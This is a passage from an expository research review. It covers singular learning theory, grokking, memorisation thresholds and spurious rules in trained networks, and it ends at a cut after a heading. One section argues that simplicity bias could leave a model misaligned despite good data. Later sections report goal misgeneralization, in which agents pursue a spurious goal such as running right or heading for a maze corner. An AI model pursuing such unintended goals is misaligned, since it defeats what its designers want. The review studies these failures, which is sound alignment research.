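In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the predicted crossing on a network small enough for them to calculate the loss and λ of its main solutions. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is ever nonzero, compresses them into two and tries to reconstruct the original six. Its 18 parameters are six biases and the two coordinates of six arrows in a plane, with one arrow for each input. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network always outputs zero for the sixth input. In the other, all six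 arrows form a hexagon.

| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The pentagon is simpler because the unused arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary within limits without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three parameters, and each adds one half to λ.

With only its two leading terms, the formula predicts a crossing at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also estimated the constant term. The hexagon needs longer arrows, which are less probable under their prior, and this adds a penalty of about 2.75 nats. Including the constant term moves the predicted crossing to 601 examples.

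To check this, they drew samples from the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits parameter settings in proportion to their probability. They used ten training sets at each size and classified the samples by shape. The hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, as predicted. Below 400 examples, the classification was unreliable.

This is good evidence that the trade-off occurs in a real posterior, at about the predicted dataset size. But the accuracy of the prediction depended on the constant, which Chen and colleagues describe as poorly understood in general. The switch is also gradual, which in statistical physics makes it a crossover. If we compare only these two solutions, the formula gives the hexagon 7% of the probability at 450 examples and 94% at 750. A difference of 1.5 in λ is too small to make the switch abrupt.

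### Rewards in place of labels

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. The paper replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the average reward of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and the best achievable average. The data are n recorded episodes, and the probability of a policy falls exponentially with n times its estimated regret.

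The free energy then has the same form as before, so a simpler policy with higher regret dominates until n/ln n reaches Δλ divided by the regret gap. The proof for the best policies assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the model can represent an optimal policy. Doubling every reward doubles the regret gap, so the formula gives a definite critical size only once the reward scale is fixed.

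Elliott and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner and collect any cheese on a shortest path there, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the estimated λ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these three stages, while regret fell from each stage to the next.

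Going to the corner is a spurious rule here, and the episodes with cheese elsewhere are the disambiguating examples. The simpler policies came first, which fits the theory. But the experiment followed single training runs, in which the number of episodes and the number of training steps increased together, so it doesn't test the formula for the critical dataset size. In some other settings, the network skipped the middle stage.

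### Why the trade-off might work against alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the trade-off could make this harder even when the training data are perfect. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers align models mostly by choosing training data, including examples of good behaviour and human judgements of the model's answers. They don't program the behaviour directly.
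2. Good behaviour follows many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model needs a complex solution to reproduce it exactly.
3. The same data contain shortcuts, simpler solutions that match the specification on most training inputs but not all.
4. A Bayesian learner gives a shortcut more probability than the aligned solution as long as n/ln n is below Δλ/ΔL.
5. Gradient training has a similar preference for simple solutions.

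If all five hold, a model can end up misaligned even though the aligned solution has the lowest loss. Enough data would correct this, but the developers might stop too early. With the numbers used above, 100,000 examples would be more than enough for a loss gap of 0.01 nats but far too few for a gap of 0.001. The smaller gap would also be harder to notice in the average loss.

The formula in the fourth premise holds only asymptotically, for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, whereas in the statistical physics of the perceptron the network and the dataset grow together. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a blog post critical of the approach, argues that in high-dimensional networks the error at finite n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, one of the mathematicians developing the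 theory, told Filan that unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions, and that their relevance to very large models remained unclear.

A constant term can move the crossing considerably. In the example with Δλ = 50 and ΔL = 0.01, an extra 100 nats in favour of the simpler rule would move it from 54,500 to about 65,400 examples. If we treat a pretrained model as the prior, more pretraining changes only the constant, so we can't predict its effect from the two leading terms.

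Another objection in the blog post is that the theory needs exactly flat directions. Suppose that moving a parameter by one unit raises the loss per example by a millionth of a nat. With 10,000 examples, the total loss rises by only 0.01 nats, so the data barely constrain the parameter. With 100 million, it rises by 100 nats, which is enough to constrain it. The parameter counts in full towards the theoretical λ at every dataset size, but the complexity that matters in practice rises with n.

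The premise about gradient training is even less secure. A Bayesian learner weighs entire regions of parameter settings, while gradient descent follows a single path. Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during gradient training, even though the posterior makes that switch. The changes they did see generally lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an in-context regression experiment in which training approached the simpler solution first.

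Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers a partial explanation for why noise in training might favour a low λ. The paper studies gradient descent with random noise, in the limit of very small steps, once the loss has reached zero. For a loss of a⁴b², the line b = 0 has λ = 1/2 and the line a = 0 has λ = 1/4. Larsson's calculation suggests that a learner starting on the first line drifts until it meets the second and then stays there. This drift requires a path of zero-loss settings between the two solutions, and Larsson has not yet proved that the full process converges to the predicted motion. The noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which comes from training on small batches, also varies with direction and position. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that this noise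 can leave training stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not get stuck. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, conclude that the final settings locally follow a posterior modified to account for which settings training can reach.

Even if gradient training did follow the posterior, the aligned solution might not be the more complex one. A shortcut can require extra machinery. In the diamond example, the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. Complexity in this theory refers to a network's parameters, not to the length of a rule in words, so the many exceptions in human values don't determine which solution has the higher λ. Wang and Murfet's results suggest that this can also depend on the training mix.

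If the aligned solution is simpler and fits at least as well, more data only strengthens the learner's preference for it. If it is simpler but labelling errors make it fit slightly worse, more data shifts the learner from the aligned solution to a more complex one that fits better, as can happen with the ideal learner.

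## At what dataset size do trained networks stop memorising?

Singular learning theory predicts when an ideal Bayesian learner switches from one solution to another. In networks trained by gradient descent, researchers have most closely measured the switch from memorising examples to learning the general rule behind them.

The standard task is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A network trained on some of them often reaches perfect accuracy on those pairs while failing on nearly all the others. After much more training on the same pairs, it gets the others right too. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

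### Memorising costs more with each example

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as a competition between two circuits, parts of the network that each compute an answer. The memorising circuit stores the training pairs. The general circuit turns the inputs a and b into angles, adds them, and scores each candidate answer c using terms of the form cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113). Each term equals 1 for the correct answer. With k = 1 alone, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds terms for several values of k to separate the correct answer from the wrong ones.

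After a network gets every training pair right, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the correct answers, which takes larger weights. Weight decay discourages this growth by penalising the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights, and training with weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In a simplified simulation by Varma and colleagues, the general circuit never took over when it was less efficient, and test loss fell without delay when both circuits learned equally fast.

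The general circuit needs no extra weight to handle a new example, because it already gets the answer right, while the memorising circuit needs extra weight to store it. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than the general circuit for very small datasets and less efficient for large ones, with a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

The simplified model also shows whether the switch is a jump. Let w_M and w_G be the scores that the memorising and general circuits contribute to the correct answer. Suppose a score w requires weights of total length P·w^(1/κ), where P is the circuit's cost and κ measures how quickly the score grows as the weights are scaled up. For a given total score w_M + w_G, weight decay favours the split that minimises

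P_M²·w_M^(2/κ) + P_G²·w_G^(2/κ)

If κ is 2 or more, the network at the minimum uses only the circuit with the lower P, so it should switch abruptly to the general circuit when P_M rises above P_G. If κ is below 2, it uses both circuits, with w_G/w_M = (P_M/P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)). At κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation, the general circuit supplies 34% of the score when P_M is 20% below P_G, and 63% when P_M is 20% above it. At κ = 1.8, the shares are 2% and 96%. Weight decay strength does not appear in this ratio, so it should not affect the critical dataset size.

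### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights had to be for each circuit, using networks that had only one of the circuits. They trained the memorising networks on random labels, which follow no rule and so can only be memorised. For the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the cosine terms accounted for more than 95% of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, while the size of the weights the general networks needed stayed the same. The required size varied considerably between random seeds, and a few memorising networks needed smaller weights than the general ones.

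In a second experiment, Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the general algorithm from all 12,769 pairs and continued training them on a subset of those pairs, all of which the networks already answered correctly. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the pairs left out fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "ungrokking". As predicted, the subset size below which it happened was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, and the same was true of most of the nine other tasks they tested.

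Ungrokking is better evidence for a critical dataset size than grokking is, because the networks that ungrokked had already learned the general circuit and then lost it. A network that starts from random weights may fail to generalize on a small dataset because it never finds that circuit.

### Why there is no single critical size

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might learn a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs from random weights, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six runs showed "semi-grokking", in which test accuracy rose late to a middling level and stayed there until training ended. Many others paused at a middling level and then generalized fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million passes over the data, stayed there for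 10 million more, and then rose to 100% as its weights shrank. The researchers suspect that this network had learned a second, more efficient version of the general circuit.

The critical size also depends on where training starts. One run that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that started with the general algorithm ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds, and those circuits differ in efficiency.

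Either hysteresis or slow learning would produce a gap in this direction, and the long pauses suggest that slow learning explains at least part of it. On small datasets, networks that started from the general solution also reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the randomly initialised networks had not found the best solution available. The lower figure is probably closer to the dataset size at which the preferred solution changes. Around that figure, test accuracy varied steeply but smoothly with dataset size, which fits a mixture of circuits better than a jump.

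Even at a fixed dataset size, whether a network groks can vary from run to run. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, each with 40% of the possible pairs, and only 168 grokked.

### Is grokking a phase transition?

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) used a theory of simple networks to derive a connection between grokking and first-order transitions. Testing this connection on trained networks requires comparing several system sizes.

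In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo p, for primes up to 397, with 50 seeds per setting. They treated p as the system size, and their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is in five directions. As p increased, the order parameter changed more steeply with the share of pairs used for training. They also computed a statistic from its spread across seeds and plotted it against the training share. The curves for different primes crossed at nearly the same share, about 39% in a first sweep and 42% in a finer one. The peak in the variation between seeds kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth crossover it should level off.

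This is good evidence against a simple crossover, but it does not show a jump. Near the crossing point, the runs formed one group instead of the two expected at a first-order transition. Another statistic suggested a first-order transition for the two largest primes, so Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is first-order.

Bi and colleagues stopped training after 40,000 steps, so their boundary probably marks the amount of data that lets a network generalize within that time. It may not be the size at which the general solution becomes preferable. For a modulus of 113, 40% of the pairs is about 5,100 examples, while the networks in the ungrokking experiment kept much of their accuracy with under 1,000, although the two experiments used somewhat different networks.

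Training time depends strongly on the amount of data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time to grok was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the share of pairs used for training. Using 41% more data halved the time, whereas doubling the network's width reduced it only by a factor of 1.2. As the dataset shrinks towards the critical size, the time probably grows much faster than this power law, since Varma and colleagues describe a super-exponential rise. Noise also affects training time. In the theory of *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network must escape from a metastable solution, and the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate.

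*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that smaller models generalised without the delay seen in grokking, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the dataset. According to the paper, the delay starts at the model size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. That model size is therefore a different quantity from the size at which memorising stops being the better solution.

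In singular learning theory's account, both solutions fit the training data, but the general one has a lower learning coefficient λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimated λ during training on addition modulo 53, averaging over 100 seeds. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, which fits this account. However, the paper's formulas don't establish that the general solution has the lower λ. With 1,024 hidden units, they give a λ of at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for a typical general solution. The first figure treats one layer as frozen, so the two aren't directly comparable, and the paper notes that trained networks may fall below the second. Lakkapragada found only a weak relationship between the change in free energy and how long grokking takes.

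### Memorising tasks instead of examples

A transformer can also memorise whole tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, and the answer to an input is the weighted sum of its numbers, plus noise. The model is given up to 16 inputs with their answers and has to predict each answer from the pairs before it.

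All the training sequences came from a fixed set of M tasks. One good strategy is to memorise those tasks and average them, weighted by how well each fits the pairs seen so far. The other is ridge regression, which works as well on new tasks as on the training tasks. Memorising gives the lower training loss for any finite M, because it averages over only the tasks that occur in training.

Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising strategy, while those trained on many behaved like ridge regression, even though they could have achieved a lower training loss. For an eight-layer model, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model towards memorising below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it. The crossover was smooth, but these opposite movements suggest that it would become abrupt as the number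 of sequences per task goes to infinity.

Stronger weight decay lowered this threshold but did not change the one in modular addition. This is probably because both circuits in modular addition can fit the training set perfectly, so only their relative efficiency matters. In the regression task, the memorising strategy fits the training set better, but a stronger penalty on its complexity can outweigh that advantage.

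*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower threshold in a two-layer model. The model memorised up to 128 tasks, approximated ridge regression from 362 tasks upwards, and ended in between with 182 or 256. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first moved towards ridge regression and later abandoned it for memorising. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between ridge regression, which is simpler, and memorising, which is more accurate. Their estimates of λ for the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, as they should if this explanation is right, but levelled off above 32 tasks.

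By the same reasoning, a model should eventually stop using ridge regression, however many tasks it is trained on. Carroll and colleagues did not see this happen above the threshold, and they do not settle why. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model four times longer, and its threshold did not change.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, suggest that the switch can simply take too long to observe. In their model, the log-odds in favour of memorising after N training steps are

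γ·N^(1−a)·ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the extra loss of the general strategy, ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorising one, and a and γ describe how quickly training accumulates evidence. A third fitted number sets how strongly complexity counts in ΔK. Memorising takes over when N reaches (ΔK/(γ·ΔL)) to the power 1/(1−a). More tasks increase ΔK and reduce ΔL, so the switch comes later. If a were 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would quadruple the time until the switch. With only these three numbers fitted per setting, the predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 or higher with the trained models' position between the two strategies.

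Wurgaft and colleagues studied a related problem, predicting draws from urns, and saw models drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues reported for regression. The change was rapid near the boundary but followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Wider models also memorised more. The number of tasks needed to stop memorising, if measured after a fixed amount of training, may therefore rise if the model is larger or trains for longer.

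### When more data slow the learning of a rule

Once a dataset is large enough for a network to learn the rule, enlarging it further can slow learning. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports this for transformers trained on 200 to 100,000 examples to fill in the table of scores that a standard algorithm uses to align two strings of DNA letters. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new examples when the training set was of intermediate size, and needed more updates with larger sets. Direct multiplication of three-digit numbers showed no such slowdown.

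The result depends on measuring training in updates. The networks saw 160 examples per update, so the full 50,000 updates amount to 1,600 passes over 5,000 examples but only 80 passes over 100,000. Larger datasets needed less training when it is measured in passes, and So and colleagues do not claim that more data lowers the accuracy a network eventually reaches.

Part of the slowdown may occur because chance patterns fade in larger samples. In the rule that So and colleagues studied, a cell becomes 1 only when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If zeros and ones are equally common, one neighbour alone gives no information about the answer. But in a sample of 200 rows, a chance correlation of about 7% between a neighbour and the answer is typical, compared with 0.7% in 20,000 rows. These chance correlations may help the network start learning the full rule.

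To test this, the researchers trained networks on rows of 20 cells with 13 to 15 ones. The right neighbour in these rows is usually 1, so the answer is 1 about 30% of the time when the left neighbour is 1 and about 70% of the time when it is 0. At larger dataset sizes, networks trained on these rows learned the rule in far fewer updates, even when tested on ordinary rows. The biased rows also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

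If an experimenter trains on every dataset for the same number of updates, a rule could therefore appear at one dataset size and disappear at a larger one, even though the solution that training favours has not changed.

### Does the same threshold apply to a spurious rule?

These experiments show that the amount of data alone can change which solution a trained network keeps. But pure memorising is unusually easy to displace with more data, because the network has to memorise almost every new example. A network that uses a spurious rule has to memorise only the examples that contradict the rule.

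Suppose the general circuit incurs the same weight-decay penalty as memorising 1,000 examples, and each memorised example adds equally to the penalty. Pure memorising then loses its advantage at 1,000 examples. A spurious rule with nine-tenths of the intended rule's penalty loses its advantage once the network has to memorise 100 exceptions to it. If the two rules give different answers on one training example in a thousand, that takes 100,000 examples. If they give the same answer on every training example, weight decay favours the spurious rule at every dataset size. The critical sizes measured for modular addition are therefore a poor guide to how much data would remove a spurious rule.

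Memorising is easier to detect than a spurious rule, since it fails on most new examples from the same source. Modular addition also offers an unusually clear choice between memorising and a general rule. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp change relies on there being no circuits between the memorising and general ones. They expect realistic tasks to involve many families of circuits with different efficiencies and learning speeds. A network could therefore move from a spurious rule to the intended one through partly correct versions.

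In-context regression is closer to a choice between rules, because both strategies are coherent and do well on the training tasks. But if the designers want the model to solve new tasks, the training data favour the wrong strategy. More sequences from the same tasks strengthen the evidence for memorising, just as more data with systematic labelling errors strengthen the evidence for a spurious rule. Adding new tasks weakens the evidence for memorising by making that strategy more complex and less advantageous.

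## How much data makes a trained model prefer the intended rule?

A direct test of which rule a network prefers needs training data that fit both rules and test data on which the rules disagree. Warstadt and colleagues built 20 such tasks, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, and used them to test the effect of varying the number of disambiguating examples and the amount of pretraining, two of the three kinds of "more data".

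### Twenty pairs of rules

Each task pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. The intended rule uses the grammatical feature: whether the main verb is an "-ing" form, or whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective or a control construction (such as "Sue is eager to sleep", where Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep). The spurious rule uses the surface feature: whether the sentence contains "the", begins with "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length or is in title case.

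A training set has 10,000 sentences, so replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of them gives 10, 30 or 100 disambiguating examples. The test sentences come from different templates, so a model can't score well by recognising the template. The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct answers under the intended rule, measured on disambiguating sentences. If a model makes the same number of errors in each class, an accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5, and 50% gives 0. A model that follows neither rule can therefore score 0.

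Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 models, three on each of four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. They added the published model RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned every model (trained it further on the task itself) for every task and every mix, at three learning rates. They also used nine control tasks, in which a single feature determined the label, to test whether a model could learn each feature at all. If a model did poorly on a control, they excluded its results on tasks with that feature. The experiment took 3,471 runs.

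### Where each model changes over

With more pretraining, the models needed fewer disambiguating examples to change from the spurious rule to the intended one:

| Pretraining text | Share at the changeover | Disambiguating sentences in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Incomplete even at 1% | More than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
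| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion words | Already under way at 0% | None on some tasks |

These counts are similar to the roughly 39 examples an ideal learner needs to overcome a 100-bit head start, but nobody has measured the head start in these models.

The table averages over pairs of rules with very different results. Even with no disambiguating examples, most models ignored sentence length and chose the grammatical rule, but they had a strong tendency to rely on title case. When the grammatical feature was an irregular verb and the surface feature was title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never learned to rely on the verb. A model may therefore need different amounts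 of data to drop a spurious rule and to learn the intended one.

Without disambiguating examples, RoBERTa-base still followed the surface rule much of the time. But it was the only model that usually followed the grammatical rule when the surface feature was the word "the", even though "the" predicted every training label.

Models needed far less text to recognise a feature than to prefer it. Most models, including those pretrained on 1 million words, scored near the maximum on the control tasks. However, models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and control constructions. Models began to choose grammatical rules without any disambiguating examples only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. For the two easier features, that is at least a thousand times as much text as recognition took. Finding the intended feature inside a network is therefore weak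 evidence that the network will use it.

The controls may overstate how much the models learned in pretraining, since a model could learn the feature from the thousands of clear examples in the control task. Even so, these models were able to learn the intended rule, but they learned the other rule when both fitted the data.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to pretrain language models on limited text, reuses the tasks. It summarises the earlier result as showing that models like RoBERTa need more than a billion words to score above zero overall. A model can score above zero and still often give the spurious answer. At a score of 0.1, with equal errors in both classes, it does so on 45% of disambiguating sentences.

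### Were these changes jumps?

Warstadt and colleagues call each changeover a phase transition, but their experiment can't distinguish a jump from a steep, smooth change because they tested only four mixes. A score that climbed steadily from −1 at 10 disambiguating sentences to +1 at 30 would produce the same results as one that jumped at 17. Every run began from the pretrained weights, so the experiment could not reveal hysteresis. We also can't check whether the change sharpens in larger models, because the researchers chose the model size separately for each amount of pretraining text.

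The scores fall into groups, but each distribution pools 20 tasks, so the groups could come from differences between tasks. Suppose half the tasks switch smoothly from one rule to the other at around 15 disambiguating sentences, and the other half at around 60. With 30 sentences, the pool would contain one group of scores near +1 and another near −1, even though runs on the same task would agree.

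The trend with pretraining data is better supported, since it appears in individual tasks as well as in the pooled scores. The evidence is weakest for the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words, because the 30-billion-word model, RoBERTa-base, is a single model that another team pretrained on a wider range of text.

### Examples that fit both rules can also decide

*Sometimes I am a Tree* reports an effect like the one in Wang and Murfet's parentheses experiment, but in small transformers trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, the model has to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules fit every question in the training set, but they give different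 results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

The training set also included statements that the model only had to copy. Copying moves no verb, so these statements can't show which verb a question should move, but they determined whether the models learned the hierarchical rule. Without copied statements, all 50 runs failed to learn it. The same happened when the copied statements had extra clauses only at the end, like the one about the dogs. When they had a clause between the subject and its verb, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. The researchers' explanation is that predicting the verb in such a sentence requires tracking which noun it belongs to, and that word order alone is a poor guide to this, while a tree structure is more efficient.

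In a second task, the model had to choose the right present-tense form of a verb, such as "walk" or "walks". Under the linear rule, the verb agrees with the nearest noun, and under the hierarchical rule, it agrees with the subject. Both rules fitted every training sentence. The researchers kept the number of training sentences fixed and varied the share that had a clause between subject and verb. At 5%, most runs did worse than chance on disambiguating sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose to 50%, most runs learned the hierarchical rule. The number of disambiguating examples therefore can't predict the critical dataset size on its own.

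The variety of the sentences had a separate effect. More variety made the models follow a general rule, and the type of sentence determined which one. The researchers trained models on 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements of the kind that favours the hierarchical rule, changing only the number of distinct grammatical structures among the statements. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had been trained on. With between 5 and 20, accuracy on disambiguating questions rose and fell during training. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements were of the simpler kind, more variety among the remaining 1% made the runs settle on the linear rule.

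When the copied statements mixed both types, the result depended on the random seed. With 10% of the simpler type, some runs settled near 0% accuracy on disambiguating questions, some near 100%, and others kept oscillating. This resembles the split expected near a first-order transition, but the two groups are clear only when the unstable runs are excluded. The measure of stability may also exaggerate the split because it is based on how much accuracy changed between checkpoints, and near 0% or 100% the underlying probabilities can drift a long way without changing the accuracy.

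### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The same ambiguity arises when agents are trained on rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

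Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between 0% and 2%, so a much smaller share might have been enough.

Success rates in this game are easy to misread because an agent that only goes right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels, 2% of which would be 2,000. An agent trained with the coin always at the end got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. This may not indicate even partial success, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

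The kind of disambiguating level matters as well as the share. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and this was enough for the agent to find it anywhere at test time. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. This may be because going to the corner first is only a short detour when the cheese is close by, so each disambiguating level provides only weak evidence.

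Even a single agent can learn two different spurious rules. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. Using the critic's estimates as the order parameter might therefore give a different critical share than using the agent's behaviour.

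### Does the number matter, or the share?

For the ideal learner with two rules, only the number of disambiguating examples matters. The sentence experiment can't test this, because every training set had 10,000 sentences, so the number of disambiguating examples and their share of the set always rose together.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the share of training data that distinguishes the intended goal from a spurious one matters for agents. They trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The spurious goals were going to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually was; going to a dish that usually held the cheese; and collecting keys, which were usually scarce and were useful only for opening chests. With standard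 training, the mouse followed the spurious goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze.

The program generated new levels throughout training, so a longer run also contained more disambiguating levels. But training for substantially longer made the mouse only slightly more robust in the dish maze. If only the number of disambiguating levels mattered, ten times as much training at 0.1% should have worked about as well as the original amount at 1%.

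Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share ε of the levels are disambiguating. An agent that pursues the spurious goal perfectly then loses at most ε in average reward. If training stops within δ of the best possible average reward, and ε is no larger than δ, the agent can end up with the spurious goal. For example, if 1% of levels are disambiguating and training usually ends 0.02 short of the best possible average, the average reward doesn't rule out the spurious goal, however many levels the agent has played. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it occurs depends on the inductive bias.

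One remedy is to select training levels on which the agent has high regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly on disambiguating levels, so this selection increases their share. In the corner maze, all the selection methods worked when 1% of the source levels were disambiguating. The strongest method used exact values for the best achievable reward and worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested. The same method with estimated values did worse than standard training in the key maze, where the estimates were poor because the agent rarely achieved a high reward by chance.

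The corner maze also gives some evidence that the change from one rule to the other is gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained mouse per setting with the cheese in many places. Mice trained on a larger share of disambiguating levels reached the cheese in more of those places, and a mouse that reaches it in half of them follows neither rule exactly.

### When large networks memorise the exceptions

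The share can also be decisive in large image classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people were women, so gender was a spurious feature and blond men were the main exceptions. The researchers gave small groups extra weight in training and measured the error on whichever group did worst. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of that group in training and 25.6% at test time. The largest networks fitted all the training photographs but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group at test time.

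In their linear model of this effect, each input has an intended feature, a spurious feature and many random features that are useful only for memorising. Training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training set. Each memorised example requires extra weight on its random features, so the sum grows with the number of memorised examples.

If the spurious rule requires less memorising than the intended one, more data of the same mix can't reverse the preference. In the earlier case, the spurious feature fails on 100 of 10,000 examples and the intended one on 500. In a million examples with the same mix, they would fail on about 10,000 and 50,000, so the spurious rule would still require less memorising. On this account, as long as the network is large enough to memorise everything, the preference would change only if the share of exceptions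 to the spurious rule rose above about 5%, whatever the size of the dataset.

In the sentence experiment, by contrast, the intended rule had no exceptions, so it required no memorising, while the spurious rule required more as the number of disambiguating sentences grew. Whether the number or the share of disambiguating examples matters may therefore depend on how reliable the intended feature is.

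If the dataset kept growing, a network of fixed size would eventually be unable to memorise it all. Sagawa and colleagues found that small networks relied mainly on the intended feature if the exceptions had enough weight, so a very large dataset might push a bigger network in the same direction. This is an extrapolation, because they varied the size of the network, not the total amount of data with the mix held constant.

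When the researchers discarded photographs until every group was as small as the smallest, 3.4% of the dataset was left. A large network trained on this remainder misclassified 15.1% of the worst group and 11.1% of all photographs. The best small network, trained on the full dataset with extra weight for small groups, misclassified 25.6% of the worst group and 11.3% of all photographs.

### More recent language models

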